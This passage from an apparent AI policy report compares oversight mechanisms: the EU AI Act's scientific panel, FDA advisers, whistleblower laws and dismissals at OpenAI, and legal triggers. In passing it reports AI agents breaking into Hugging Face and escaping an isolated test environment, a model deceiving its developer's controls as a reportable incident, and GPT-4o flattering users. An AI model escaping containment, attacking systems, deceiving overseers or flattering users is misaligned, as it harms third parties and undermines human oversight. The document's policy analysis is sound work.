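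The Commission has given two accounts of when the Act applies. It told Soares that developers' duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. But an official quoted by Punto Informatico said the Commission wouldn't apply the rules during testing, and that the Act would apply once a model got out and affected the EU market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there was no consensus, since the Act regulates products and relies on concepts such as "placing on the market".

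The Commission's best argument probably rests on Article 55, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks of developing them as well as of selling them. That duty would achieve little for development risks if development were exempt. Bloomberg's sources also describe the likely case as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The argument should be easier to make about a model already on sale than about one never released.

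Even if the Commission wins, a recall may be the wrong remedy. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a developer can say it has shut down the model and moved to another. OpenAI had already deactivated the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. Pandit suggests measures such as restricting models' internet access until the developer has fixed the safety problems.

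### How often the FDA follows its advisers

The EU panel has no record yet of disagreements with its regulator, but the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have a long one. These committees consist mainly of outside doctors and scientists. They hear from the company and from FDA staff, usually in public, and then vote on questions the agency has written. The FDA doesn't have to follow the vote.

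Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross (2019) examined 376 FDA advisory committee meetings that held votes between 2008 and 2015. The FDA departed from the committee's recommendation in 22% of cases, and about three quarters of those decisions were more restrictive than the committee had advised. The agency was also more likely to disagree when the committee was divided.

A later study by Joseph Daval, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2023) found that the FDA acted in line with 88% of committee votes on prescription drugs between 2010 and 2021. The FDA approved 97% of the new drugs that the committees favoured but turned down only 67% of those they opposed, so it was more likely to overrule a warning than an endorsement. The two studies' results may differ because the earlier one included medical devices, and because a drug that the FDA first rejects and later approves can count as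 either agreement or disagreement.

High agreement between the committees and the FDA doesn't prove that the committees have much influence. They see largely the same data as the FDA's staff, so the two groups might well have reached the same conclusion separately. A committee has influence only when it changes the agency's decision, and nobody outside the FDA can reliably identify those cases.

The FDA can also avoid disagreement by not asking its advisory committees for their opinion. Daval and colleagues found that it held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of its drug centre, said the agency wanted to stop convening committees to vote on individual drugs. The EU panel has an advantage because its members can begin an alert whether or not the Commission wants their opinion.

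### Aducanumab

In March 2019 the American company Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, because an early analysis suggested that both would fail. The full data later showed that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo. The other trial showed no benefit. In November 2020 the FDA asked its committee whether it was reasonable to treat the successful trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Of the eleven members who voted, ten said no and one was uncertain.

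The FDA approved the drug on June 7, 2021. It used a faster procedure that accepts an indirect sign of benefit, in this case the removal of amyloid plaques, protein deposits in the brain. The committee hadn't voted on whether that sign was good enough. Three of its members resigned. The FDA argued that patients had a serious disease and few options, and it required Biogen to run another trial. But about four in ten patients on the high dose had brain swelling or small bleeds, so approving a drug that didn't work would have harmed patients.

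In December 2021 the European Medicines Agency's committee recommended against approving the drug. In April 2022 Medicare, the US government's health insurer for older people, limited coverage to patients in clinical trials. Few patients took the drug. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling it and end the new trial. It attributed the decision to business priorities rather than safety or effectiveness.

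So the withdrawal doesn't prove that the committee was right about the drug. Two similar drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, later slowed the disease modestly in trials with clearer results, and FDA committees backed both unanimously. The FDA's theory about plaques may have had more merit than the committee's vote implied. Still, the FDA had asked the committee about Biogen's evidence, and the committee was right that it was weak.

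The advice didn't override the FDA, but anyone could read the transcript and the vote. That probably made it easier for Medicare to justify refusing to pay in most cases. By contrast, if the Commission privately closed an alert about an AI model, no other authority would know about the warning.

### Ignore, answer or obey

EU medicines law sets stricter rules for rejecting expert advice than the AI Act does. If the Commission proposes a decision that goes against the EMA's opinion on a medicine, it must attach an explanation of the differences. An EU court set a similar requirement in 2002, in Pfizer's challenge to a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed. The EU's governments had banned the antibiotic although a scientific committee saw no immediate risk. The court upheld the ban, but held that an institution that disregards such an opinion must give reasons of a scientific level at least equal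 to the opinion's. Nobody has tested whether this requirement would apply to a closed alert.

A duty to answer forces officials to commit to an argument that others can check. If the AI Office closed an alert because "no real amateur would prompt a model that way", somebody could find out whether amateurs do. The duty doesn't stop a determined regulator, however, because a competent official can write plausible reasons for almost any decision.

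California's Proposition 65, a law that voters passed in 1986, makes some expert findings binding. The state must list chemicals that certain expert bodies have identified as causes of cancer, and businesses must then warn people who may be exposed. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed glyphosate, a common weedkiller, as probably carcinogenic. California listed it in 2017, although the US Environmental Protection Agency thought it unlikely to cause cancer. The cancer agency's finding bound the state even though the agency assesses only whether a substance can cause cancer at some dose, not how likely it is to do so in ordinary use. Federal courts blocked the warning before it took effect, and an appeals court confirmed in 2023 that requiring it violated businesses' freedom of speech.

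Binding findings make the most sense when the experts answer the same question that the decision depends on and a mistake is easy to reverse. An alert could meet both conditions if it required the Commission to evaluate the model but let the Commission decide whether to restrict it. The panel would then decide whether there is reason to suspect a danger, and a false alarm would take up some of the developer's staff time and a few weeks of testing. A recall is a much greater burden, so the Commission should keep that decision but have to answer the panel in public, with secrets removed.

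### Choosing the experts and counting their votes

Membership matters more when a panel has more power. EU member states insisted on national quotas for the scientific panel, according to *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025). Each country gets between one and three members if it has suitable applicants, and at least four fifths of the members must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, doubted that very small countries would all have a specialist in advanced AI, and wanted members who had tested models outside the big companies. The Commission appointed several such people, but the quotas still affect alerts because all members have an equal vote.

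Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they must publish declarations of interest. These rules still allow indirect ties. Marius Hobbhahn, a panel member, co-founded Apollo Research, which signed an agreement with OpenAI in November. A rule strict enough to exclude everyone in that position would remove many of the people who have examined frontier models directly, so it would be more sensible for such members to abstain from votes on the developer concerned. For outside experts who evaluate a model on the Commission's behalf, the 2026 regulation requires the Commission to consider any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

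The panel is less independent of the Commission. The Commission chooses the members, formally appoints the chair they recommend, and decides whether to renew their terms. A member who hopes for a second term therefore has some reason not to embarrass the Commission. This matters little when an alert contradicts a developer, but more when the Commission has already said publicly that a model is safe.

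Majority voting can also hide a serious minority view. Suppose 20 of the panel's 60 members put the chance that a model is dangerous at 30%, and the other 40 put it at 1%. The average is almost 11%, more than three times the worked example's 3.2% threshold for stopping a model altogether. But if each member votes by comparing their own estimate with that threshold, the alert fails by 20 votes to 40. Requiring fewer votes would produce more false alarms, and the regulation justifies the majority rule by the consequences that an alert can have for a developer. The panel could reduce the problem by sending the AI Office the spread of members' estimates and the minority's reasons even when a vote fails.

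### Reports that can't start an investigation

Two international bodies assess AI risks but cannot trigger an investigation. One produces the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and more than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, published in February 2026. It reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and the available safeguards, and deliberately makes no policy recommendations.

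The United Nations General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, over the objection of the United States. The panel must produce a yearly summary that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It cannot demand a developer's data, and no government has to reply to what it publishes.

This restraint means that governments that disagree about regulation can still accept a common account of the evidence. It also makes agreement easier for the experts, who are more likely to agree on what a study found than on what to do about it. A yearly report is better suited to long-running questions, such as how well tests work in general, than to an urgent dispute about one model, though it can still supply the starting probability for such a dispute.

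The EU panel could cite either report in an alert, which would bring its findings to a regulator that can act on them. But the panel should be careful about treating the reports as independent confirmation of its own view. Bengio sits on the panel and chairs the international report, so the panel and that report may share the same mistakes.

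## Whistleblowers and dissent inside organisations

Most members of the EU's scientific panel would have to vote on an alert without seeing the developer's confidential evidence, which some of the developer's employees see every day. These employees know which tests the company ran and then dropped, and what a manager replied when someone asked for more time. Outside evaluators with good access can discover some of this, but only if they think to ask and somebody answers frankly.

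Employees can also show what a developer knew. Under the state AI laws, a developer that publishes a wrong risk estimate has a defence if it believed the estimate honestly and reasonably. In the invented case, the university's result of six in ten suggests the developer was wrong. An employee who knows that the developer's own staff also got six in ten, and that the developer left this out, can show that it wasn't being honest.

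Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter by 20 Democrats in the US House of Representatives, who cite The New York Times. In late October OpenAI said that its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead when it ran them on the old records. A replay can't show how many false alarms the monitors would raise on an ordinary day, but it suggests that the two employees were asking for something useful.

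Evidence from an employee isn't independent, because the employer can fire whoever supplies it. Whistleblower laws are meant to fix this by making such retaliation illegal.

### Where a report can stall

Suppose that a week before the developer in the invented case publishes its judgement of "very low risk", one of its engineers sees the model solve six in ten problems. California's SB 53 lets the engineer report this inside the company or directly to the authorities.

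California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send the person who made a report monthly updates, and tell its officers and directors about reports and responses at least once a quarter. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, notes that the quarterly requirement doesn't apply to an officer or director whom the report accuses. The first person to read a report can still bury it. The process must be "reasonable", but *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, points out that the law doesn't define the word. The company's own lawyers, or an executive whose decision the report challenges, could run the channel. The quarterly update may reach the board only after the model's release. If a report concerns a test that only five people saw, the company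 can probably guess who made it, and the law doesn't explicitly stop the company from trying to find out.

Outside the company, the engineer can report to the attorney general or a federal authority. SB 53 exempts such reports from public-records requests, according to the California Legislature, but LawAI found no requirement that the authorities keep the engineer's identity confidential.

The response to a whistleblower's report depends on whether the developer has broken a rule. If it made a misleading statement, ignored its own framework or hid a serious incident, California's attorney general can sue. If it followed every rule but the model is still dangerous, LawAI sees no clear mandate for the attorney general to intervene. The state's Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change course, and no federal authority has established that it has jurisdiction.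 An official could therefore believe the report and still be unable to act on it. Even an official with the power to act needs experts who can judge the claim, so LawAI wants both state offices to have access to them.

### Who the laws protect

SB 53 protects any employee who reports a violation of the law. It protects employees who report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law only if they are "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks this definition could cover a large share of a company's staff or only part of its safety team, and that a court may have to decide. The law does not protect outside evaluators or contractors, although developers often hire contractors to attack models in search of weaknesses.

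| Rule | Who has protection | Belief required | Can they report lawful but dangerous conduct? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees | Reasonable cause | Yes, but only safety staff, and only for catastrophic risks | In force |
| New York labour law | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Reasonable belief | Yes, if the danger to public health or safety is substantial and specific | In force |
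| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Good faith | Yes, on a similar test | In force; SB 315 adds protection for AI workers from January 2027 |
| EU whistleblower directive | Current and former staff, contractors, shareholders and others, plus their helpers and relatives | Reasonable grounds | Only if the conduct defeats the purpose of the rules | Covers the AI Act since August 2, 2026 |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees, contractors | Reasonable belief | Yes, if the company fails to respond properly to a specific danger | Bill before the Senate |

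New York's RAISE Act relies on the state's existing labour law, which is broader than SB 53 and, as LawAI notes, can cover serious harm to a single person. But it is of little help to an engineer in California, where several of the largest AI companies are based. Illinois also has a general law that covers dangers to public safety, and its good-faith test is easier for a worker to meet.

The EU directive sets deadlines that SB 53 lacks. Companies and national authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months. A worker can go public if nobody acts in time, or if the danger is imminent. Since November 2025, the EU's AI Office has run an encrypted channel for anonymous reports. But the directive mainly concerns breaches of EU law, so it may not protect a worker who reports a danger that the AI Act doesn't cover. It is also unclear how much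 the national laws implementing the directive would help someone who works in California.

In May 2025, Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists three Republicans and three Democrats as its first sponsors. Under the bill, workers could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and those who suffered retaliation could win their job back with double back pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote in support to the chairman of the Senate health and labour committee. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. It was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress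 Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and every employee, but amendments between September 2 and 5, 2025 removed most of them, the San Francisco Public Press found. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a campaign group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the change, saying that companies feared for their trade secrets and that if more people were protected, more might use the protection unfairly. Companies do have secrets worth keeping, but the law protects reports to officials and managers, not to rivals or newspapers. Excluding contractors therefore does little for secrecy, and it leaves some of the people who test the models without the law's protection.

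The penalties are weak as well. California's labour commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, which wouldn't deter one with more than $500 million in revenue. The worker can also sue for damages and ask a court to halt the retaliation. Luskin expects long disputes over how much money a worker could recover, because SB 53 doesn't spell out back pay or punitive damages. The law also doesn't explicitly protect a worker who goes public, even when the danger is imminent. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a campaign group, made the same complaint about the 2025 expert report that preceded the law.

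The expert panel that proposed compulsory audits for California in November also recommended extending SB 53's protections to contractors and former employees, CalMatters reports. Covering former employees matters because people often speak most freely after they leave, when the company can still threaten their shares or sue them.

### Honest mistakes and lawful dangers

SB 53 still protects a worker who turns out to be wrong, if the worker had reasonable cause for the belief. Suppose the engineer's six-in-ten result came from a faulty script that marked blank answers as correct. If the engineer had made the usual checks, the belief was probably reasonable, and the law would then bar the company from punishing the engineer for the report. If the engineer had ignored a colleague's warning about the fault, the belief probably wasn't reasonable. A good-faith test is easier to meet because it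 requires only sincerity.

LawAI found that a covered employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous internal channel, but needs reasonable cause to have a claim under SB 53 if the company retaliates. Somebody with a sincere but poorly supported worry could use the channel as intended, lose their anonymity and then lose their job, with no claim under SB 53. The stricter test seems wrong for internal reports. Reading a mistaken report takes a few hours, and by the reasoning behind the 3.2% threshold in the worked example, a response that takes so little time should require very little evidence.

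Critics disagree about whether workers can report a danger under SB 53 before it does any harm. LawAI's view that they can is more convincing, because covered employees may report a danger arising from a "foreseeable and material risk" without showing that deaths are likely. The San Francisco Public Press concluded that the law mostly protects workers only after the harm, and in the same article Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, complained that a worker would need "a crystal ball" to predict the damage. But the harms the newspaper listed come from the definition of a critical safety incident, which determines who counts as a covered employee, not what they may report.

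Employees have to judge whether a single incident could pass the law's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A model that might kill hundreds of people in separate incidents over a year may not qualify. A cyberattack directed by a human would not qualify either, however large. An engineer whose career is at stake can't know whether a court would count a new kind of danger, and may well say nothing.

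Federal laws on aviation, cars and railways have protected reports about lawful but unsafe practices for years, and they cover contractors, as the San Francisco Public Press pointed out. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called it the first law he knew of to protect such reports. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) quotes a simpler standard from a Colorado bill, which would have protected workers who reasonably believed that a developer's activities posed "a substantial risk to public safety or security", without requiring them to estimate casualties.

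### The 2024 letter

Before these laws, AI companies could also silence staff through contracts. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, putting nearly $2 million in vested shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left the company, including two it had reportedly fired over alleged leaks.

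In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The signatories asked companies to drop non-disparagement agreements that covered concerns about risk, to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that existing law didn't help them because it protected reports of lawbreaking, and the risks they feared weren't illegal.

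The letter described no particular dangerous model, so nobody could use it to correct a specific risk judgement, but it did influence the rules. SB 53 has since required large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel and banned contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, though it still doesn't protect people who go public.

### OpenAI's testers and GPT-4o

Decision-makers can also hear a warning and overrule it. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and would also encourage their anger or endorse impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

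In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI described how it came to release a model that was too flattering. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but automated tests had looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release. It released the model because of the test results and user feedback, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

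The testers hadn't identified the danger precisely. They were more worried about the model's tone and style, and a company that cancelled a release after every vague complaint would probably cancel many harmless ones. But the user trial was poor evidence that the testers were wrong, because people often like flattery. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up ratings to the training, which it thought had helped cause the problem. The trial and the training could therefore both favour flattery, and the testers were the only check that didn't depend on pleasing users. Waiting a few days to find out what bothered them would have done little harm.

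OpenAI has since promised to let such concerns block a release even when the metrics look good. This gives testers more influence, but OpenAI still decides whether to keep the promise.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. All three had argued for keeping models' written reasoning visible to people. Korbak had also been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

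A month earlier, the news site The Information had reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Hindustan Times, OpenAI then suspected that staff had leaked its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, who was chief scientist at Redwood Research at the time and had worked on the METR investigation. OpenAI's security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal. OpenAI fired all three a week later.

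Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reprinted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups. He had shared a proposal on visible reasoning with Greenblatt, but says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and had removed company secrets. Wang says she lost her job for opening an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened the message by mistake and reported it at once. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports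 that the three also say they had discussed their outside contacts with board members and senior executives.

OpenAI maintains that it fired them for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces its statement, which refers to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". The company also told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (NPR's report, carried by KJZZ as *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). A spokeswoman said that Signal wasn't an approved channel but that using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said that OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself.

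Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. OpenAI has good reason to guard its model designs, and it generally keeps personnel matters private. But it hasn't published evidence of a leak, and the three fired researchers say they never received a written explanation. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* also describes an earlier dispute, in which OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

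Even if OpenAI was entirely right, its remaining staff may have concluded that speaking up was risky. Korbak said former colleagues had told them they were afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. An evaluator working in the office learns less if employees think speaking candidly could end their careers. Korbak suggested clear written rules for dealing with auditors. These would help both sides, since a company could punish a real leak without seeming to punish dissent.

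SB 53 would probably protect only some of what the three did. If they had reasonable cause to believe that less visible reasoning posed a catastrophic risk, their warnings to executives could qualify. Conversations with METR or Greenblatt wouldn't qualify, because neither is a manager or a public authority. If a worker sued and showed that a protected warning had contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired the worker anyway.

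The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR. But on November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, which had already hired Greenblatt. Constantin reports that the House Democrats, in their October 29 letter, asked OpenAI to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information and to answer 11 sets of questions by November 13. The letter came from 20 members of the minority party, who can embarrass OpenAI but can't compel it to answer.

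### What whistleblowers have achieved in finance

Finance has much better data on how often insiders expose wrongdoing. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the cases exposed by someone other than the company's management, employees exposed 17%, more than the media (13%), industry regulators (13%), auditors (10%) or the main financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%).

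Financial rewards seem to have encouraged employees to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can receive a share of the money it recovers. The act applies widely in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. The rewards may not explain the whole gap, since health care also differs from those industries in other ways. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the rewards produced more frivolous cases.

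In 2010 Congress created a similar programme at the SEC. A person whose original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money. By September 2024 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. Andrew Call and colleagues (2018) found that enforcement cases involving whistleblowers began sooner and ended in larger penalties than other cases, though this may be because whistleblowers pick the clearer cases. In its 2024 financial year the SEC had to sort through almost 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people, and made awards to 47 people.

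A reward scheme like this wouldn't transfer easily to AI safety. The SEC pays rewards out of penalties for wrongdoing that has already happened. If an engineer's warning stops a dangerous release, there may be nobody to fine, especially if the release would have been legal. The federal AI bill offers no rewards. A fund that paid for accurate warnings would need somebody to judge whether a disaster that didn't happen had been likely.

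Financial whistleblowers have often suffered professionally. Dyck and colleagues found that in 82% of the cases with a named employee, the person had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their responsibilities change significantly. The figure covers only publicly named employees who exposed major frauds, so it can't be applied to every worker who raises a concern. Laws against retaliation haven't always helped. In the first three years of claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after Enron's collapse, workers won 3.6% of the initial investigations and 6.5% of the appeals (Moberly 2007). Some of the claims were surely weak, but Moberly also found that officials had interpreted the law's scope very narrowly. SB 53's definition of a covered employee is untested and could be interpreted just as narrowly.

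Internal reports may do more good than the court cases suggest. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) examined nearly 2 million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies. Companies that received more reports faced fewer serious lawsuits over the next three years and paid less to settle them. Well-run companies may simply attract more reports, but the finding is still a reason not to assume that a company with few reports has few problems.

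### Formal dissent at the NRC and NASA

Some organisations give staff a procedure for disagreeing, so that they don't have to become whistleblowers. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an employee who objects to a draft decision can refuse to sign it and attach their reasons, which go to the decision-maker. To challenge an established position, an employee can file a "differing professional opinion". Managers appoint a small panel of people who took no part in the decision, usually including one from a list the employee suggests. The panel reports to a senior manager, who must answer in writing, and the employee can appeal.

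Michael Peck, a former NRC inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used this procedure in 2013. Geologists had found a new fault near the plant, and Peck argued that the plant should shut until its owner showed that the equipment could survive the shaking the fault might cause. The panel disagreed, and the NRC rejected Peck's appeal in September 2014. The plant kept running throughout. Unlike TEPCO's tsunami specialists, Peck got a reasoned answer from people who hadn't made the original decision, but the NRC still decided whether its own position was right.

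The procedure can also be slow. In the early 1990s Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, questioned the rules that let plants keep using some cracked steam-generator tubes. A group from the NRC's independent advisory committee did not report on his objection until 2001, when it found merit in several of his points. A 2018 internal study of reprisals at the NRC found that some staff who had dissented believed their careers had suffered, despite their written right to disagree.

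NASA reformed its procedures after losing the shuttle Columbia and its crew of seven in 2003. Foam had struck the wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but mission managers turned them down. NASA now has engineering, safety and medical authorities whose funding doesn't come from the projects they check. Anyone on a project can declare a formal dissent. The two sides write down the facts, their positions and their reasons, and present them to the next level of management. The dispute can go up to NASA's administrator.

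In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because more foam might come off its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their reasons and decided to launch. Scolese and O'Connor didn't appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely, though that doesn't prove Griffin was right. Unlike the Challenger engineers' warning, Scolese and O'Connor's reached the person who could stop the launch.

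An AI developer could easily copy this formal dissent process. OpenAI's testers, who found GPT-4o "slightly off", could have used it to object, and a named executive would have had to explain in writing why a good user trial outweighed their objection. The executive might still have released the model, but would have had a reason to ask the testers what they meant before deciding.

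## Legal triggers and powers to stop a system

NASA's administrator could launch Discovery in 2006 over the objections of his chief engineer and head of safety because NASA had no rule that tied a particular finding to a delay. Such a rule, called a trigger, states a condition in advance and requires or permits a specific action once somebody shows that the condition holds.

A complete legal trigger specifies what to measure, who measures it, what level requires action, what that action is, and how any restriction ends. Volkswagen faced such a trigger, because regulators could test its cars against a legal emissions limit themselves and withhold new certificates until the company explained why the cars exceeded it. TEPCO's tsunami estimate did not require any action, because Japan's nuclear regulator had not set a level that would require it or specified what would happen if that level was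 reached.

A less burdensome response needs less evidence to justify it, so triggers for reports should go off often, those for investigations less often and those for stops rarely. Most AI triggers now in law lead only to reports or extra paperwork. The main exception is the EU, where the Commission can investigate a model and restrict it.

| Trigger | Measure | Who measures | Level | Consequence | How it ends |
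|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU presumption of systemic risk | Computation used in training | Developer | 10^25 operations | Heavier duties | The Commission accepts a rebuttal |
| California incident report | Harm, or deception of the developer | Developer | A "critical safety incident" | Report within 15 days | No restriction to lift |
| Anthropic's threshold for AI research | Pace of AI progress | Anthropic | A doubling | Tighter security and monitoring | Anthropic can rewrite it |
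| California's proposed shutdown power | Evidence of danger | State officials | Imminent catastrophe, or serious risk of losing control | Immediate halt | The danger passes, or a court suspends the order |

### Training compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. About 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do that much work in a month. The American state laws set their threshold ten times higher.

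A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. With the notice, it can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The burden of proof is on the developer, so if the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the heavier duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, based on factors such as the model's abilities and number of users. A developer with new reasons can ask for a reassessment six months after such a designation.

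These procedures allow evidence to override the threshold in either direction. The state laws have no such procedures. A developer whose model exceeds 10^26 operations can't escape its duties by proving the model harmless, and officials can't extend those duties to a dangerous model below the threshold.

Compute is a useful measure because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, so duties can begin before anyone has built anything dangerous. A model also can't hide its training compute by behaving well in a test. But outsiders can't easily check the figure. LawAI found that in late January 2026, xAI and OpenAI were the only publicly known frontier developers under SB 53, and OpenAI was the only large one. Google and Anthropic were selling comparable models at the time, so the list probably reflects what companies had disclosed rather than what they had trained.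 California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the state's Department of Technology, when it reviews the definitions, to aim for ones that people other than the developer can verify.

Compute measures the effort that goes into training a model, and the link between that effort and the model's danger changes. More efficient training can put a risky model below the threshold, and so can training a small model on a larger one's answers. But the state laws count fine-tuning, so a developer can't escape them by splitting one long training run into two. As chips get cheaper, more companies will also cross a fixed threshold with ordinary models, and regulators will spend more of their time on systems well behind the leaders.

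California's 2025 expert report recommended that lawmakers also consider risk evaluations and how widely people use a model, according to *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025). The EU's arrangement is more practical for keeping up because the Commission can change the 10^25 figure itself unless the European Parliament or the member states object, whereas California needs a new statute.

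### Reporting incidents

SB 53 requires reports of four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

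When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California said the attack didn't meet the threshold in its first AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Nobody had died or been hurt. An incident that causes no physical harm or catastrophe can qualify only if it involves deception, and a lawyer could argue at length about whether the agents' behaviour did.

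An earlier version of New York's law would probably have covered the incident. National Law Review lists a critical failure of technical controls, unauthorised use of a model and the escape of its weights among the events that developers would have had to report. Several hundred agents leaving an isolated test environment was clearly a failure of controls.

The deadlines for reporting incidents also vary. California allows 15 days from discovery. Illinois will allow 72 hours from when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) puts New York's deadline at 72 hours after the developer determines an incident has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California and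 Illinois require developers to warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

All these deadlines run from when the developer learns of an incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly gets more time. OpenAI learned of the break-in about a week after it happened, so even if the law had covered the attack, a 72-hour deadline would have expired about ten days after it. A duty to monitor would help more than a shorter deadline. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants SB 53 to require monitoring during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. California's expert panel recommended in November that developers report more kinds of incident and report them within 48 hours, according to CalMatters.

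Both developers and members of the public can report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. A worrying test result doesn't count as an incident, so the university group in the invented case couldn't use this route to submit its six-in-ten result.

The office can pass a report to the governor, the legislature or other agencies. From January 2027, it must also publish a yearly summary without company names. It can't order the developer to change anything, so a report may lead to a better law in a few years but won't stop the model that caused the incident.

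### The release ban that New York dropped

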